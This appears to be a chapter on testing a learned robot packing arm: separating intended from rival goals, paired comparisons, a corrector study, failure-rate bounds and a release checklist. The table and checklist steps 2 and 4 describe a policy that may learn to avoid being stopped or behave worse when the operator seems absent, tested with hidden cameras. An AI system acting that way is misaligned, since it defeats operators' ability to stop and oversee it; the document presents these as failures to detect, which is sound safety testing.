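A robot meant to fill the free compartment of a carton may instead have learned to fill the left one. When the left compartment is free, both goals predict the same movement, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand successes don't change the odds. A trial with a jar already in the left compartment and the right one free can distinguish the two goals. If the arm chooses the wrong compartment for its goal in one trial in twenty, whichever goal it has, then placing a new jar on the right multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

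To find rival goals, someone has to go through the training recordings and look for anything that was always present when the arm earned its reward. For the packing arm, the list might include:

| Intended goal | Rival goal | Scene that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the free compartment | Fill the left compartment | Only the right compartment is free |
| Pack the jar | Pack whatever stands at the front of the belt | Jar and tin swap places |
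| Keep jars whole | Avoid being stopped | Fragile dummy jars, with the operator apparently away and a hidden camera behind the flap |

The new scene must also be solvable, because otherwise a failure isn't evidence that the robot learned the wrong goal. Ide and colleagues kept only positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. On the factory floor, the operator can check this by packing a few jars into the test carton with the hand controller.

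Each test should change only one thing. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) keeps the simulated scenes and all settings fixed and changes the instruction, either by replacing a noun or by substituting a random sentence. For the carton test, a useful control is a carton with new printing whose left compartment is still free. If the arm fails with that carton too, the unfamiliar carton may be causing the failure, regardless of which goal the arm has learned.

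The policy's settings need the same care. A VLA usually plans a series of movements and carries out several before it looks again. When Ide and colleagues had π0.5 carry out 10 movements instead of 50 between looks, its success rate in the new positions rose from 40.2% to 89.5%. They also found that LIBERO-Plus had added camera settings to most of its instructions, as in "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the success rates of two small models by up to 51.7 percentage points and changed those of the other eight by at most 8.2. The log should therefore contain the exact text the policy received.

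Every run then goes into one of three groups: the intended goal, the rival goal, or neither, for example if the arm only knocks the jar against the rim. A second person should sort some of the runs independently. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two people judged whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour in 117 runs, and they agreed on 91% of them.

If the arm pursued the rival goal, the team should score those runs with the training reward. A high score means the reward is wrong, as when a reward model rewarded opening the wrong drawer. A low score suggests goal misgeneralization.

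### Was it the correction or a lucky second try?

A robot that fails at a task may succeed on the next attempt even if nothing about the robot has changed. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this effect matters. The researchers left π0.5 unchanged and added a small network that took over for 40 steps whenever the arm stalled. The network had learned from 116 rescues planned by a program that could read the simulator's hidden state.

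They tested the corrector on four simulated tasks. For each of 324 starting scenes per task, they ran the robot with and without the corrector, three times each, which gave 3,888 pairs. As a control, they also ran the unaided robot again in the same scenes, and they wrote down beforehand how they would judge the results. The corrector raised success at hitting a block with a hammer by 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). Success on the other three tasks changed by 0.6, 2.3 and −0.8 points, none distinguishable from zero.

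The control changes how the hammer result looks. With the corrector, 63.5% of the failed runs turned into successes, which sounds like a remarkable rescue rate. But 43.2% of them also succeeded when the robot simply tried again. Some successes turned into failures as well. If b is the success rate without help, ρ the share of failures rescued and β the share of successes spoiled, the net gain is:

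ρ(1 − b) − βb

Corrector: 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 ≈ 0.135

Second try: 0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54 ≈ 0

The corrector is worth using only if ρ/β is greater than b/(1 − b), so when a robot already succeeds often, the corrector must spoil very few runs.

Sheng and colleagues also tested whether the learning was necessary. A script that waited a fixed time and then moved the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier gained 15.3 points. Pausing the arm or making one fixed movement gained less than two points. Sheng and colleagues report only that they found no difference between the script and the network, because the result was too uncertain to call the two equally good under the rules set in advance.

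The evidence is limited because all of it comes from simulation and only one task showed an effect, but the design would suit many studies of robot correction. It also revealed a problem with comparing success rates measured at different times. Across eleven repeats of the hammer test with the same code and scenes, the unaided robot's success rate varied by up to 14.5 percentage points.

On a real arm, the team can mark the positions of the jar and carton with tape to repeat each arrangement, since there is no simulator seed to reuse. For each arrangement, the team should run the old version twice and the new one once, in random order and on the same day.

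Pairing can also make a small difference easier to detect. Suppose two versions each pack the same 100 cartons. Both succeed on 76 cartons, both fail on 10, only the new version succeeds on 12, and only the old one succeeds on 2. If the results are treated as separate samples, the success rates of 88% and 78% differ by 10 points with an uncertainty of about 10 points, so the gap could be luck. In a paired comparison, only the 14 cartons with different outcomes matter, and two equally good versions would split them at least that unevenly only about 1.3% of the time.

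### How many trials are enough

Sixty jars without a breakage sounds convincing. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

On a line that packs 2,000 jars a day, such a result doesn't rule out nearly 100 broken jars a day. When no failures occur in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

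| Trials | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Sixty runs with the same carton on the same afternoon provide less evidence than this, because they share whatever was special about that carton and afternoon. Sheng and colleagues handled a similar problem by grouping the three repeats of each scene when they calculated their intervals. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so no number of trials with the left compartment free can put a limit on failures with the right one free.

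### Release, retrain or roll back

1. Write down the jobs, the number of trials and the results that would block a release before anyone runs a test. Freeze the policy, its settings and the wording of the instructions.
2. Press the stop button during every phase of the job. If a stop fails or comes late, take the robot out of service until it works.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same cartons. Keep the old version if the new one breaks more jars or leaves more of any type on the belt, and check the penalties before retraining.
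4. Compare hours with the operator present and apparently absent. If the arm does worse when she seems to be away, roll back and take stops out of the reward.
5. Run the scenes that separate the intended goal from its rivals, along with the tests for old mistakes. If the arm follows a rival goal, repair the reward or vary the training scenes, depending on how the reward scores those runs. Then retrain and start again from step 1.
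6. Calculate the upper limit for each serious kind of failure. If it is too high for unattended work, run more trials or release the arm only under supervision.
7. Release it only for the jars, cartons and instructions that the tests covered, and keep the previous version ready to load.
8. Have a second rater check a random sample of runs every week. If the operator is missing more mistakes, shorten her shifts and stop using the intervention rate as evidence. If broken jars exceed the limit set in step 1, roll back first and look for the cause afterwards.
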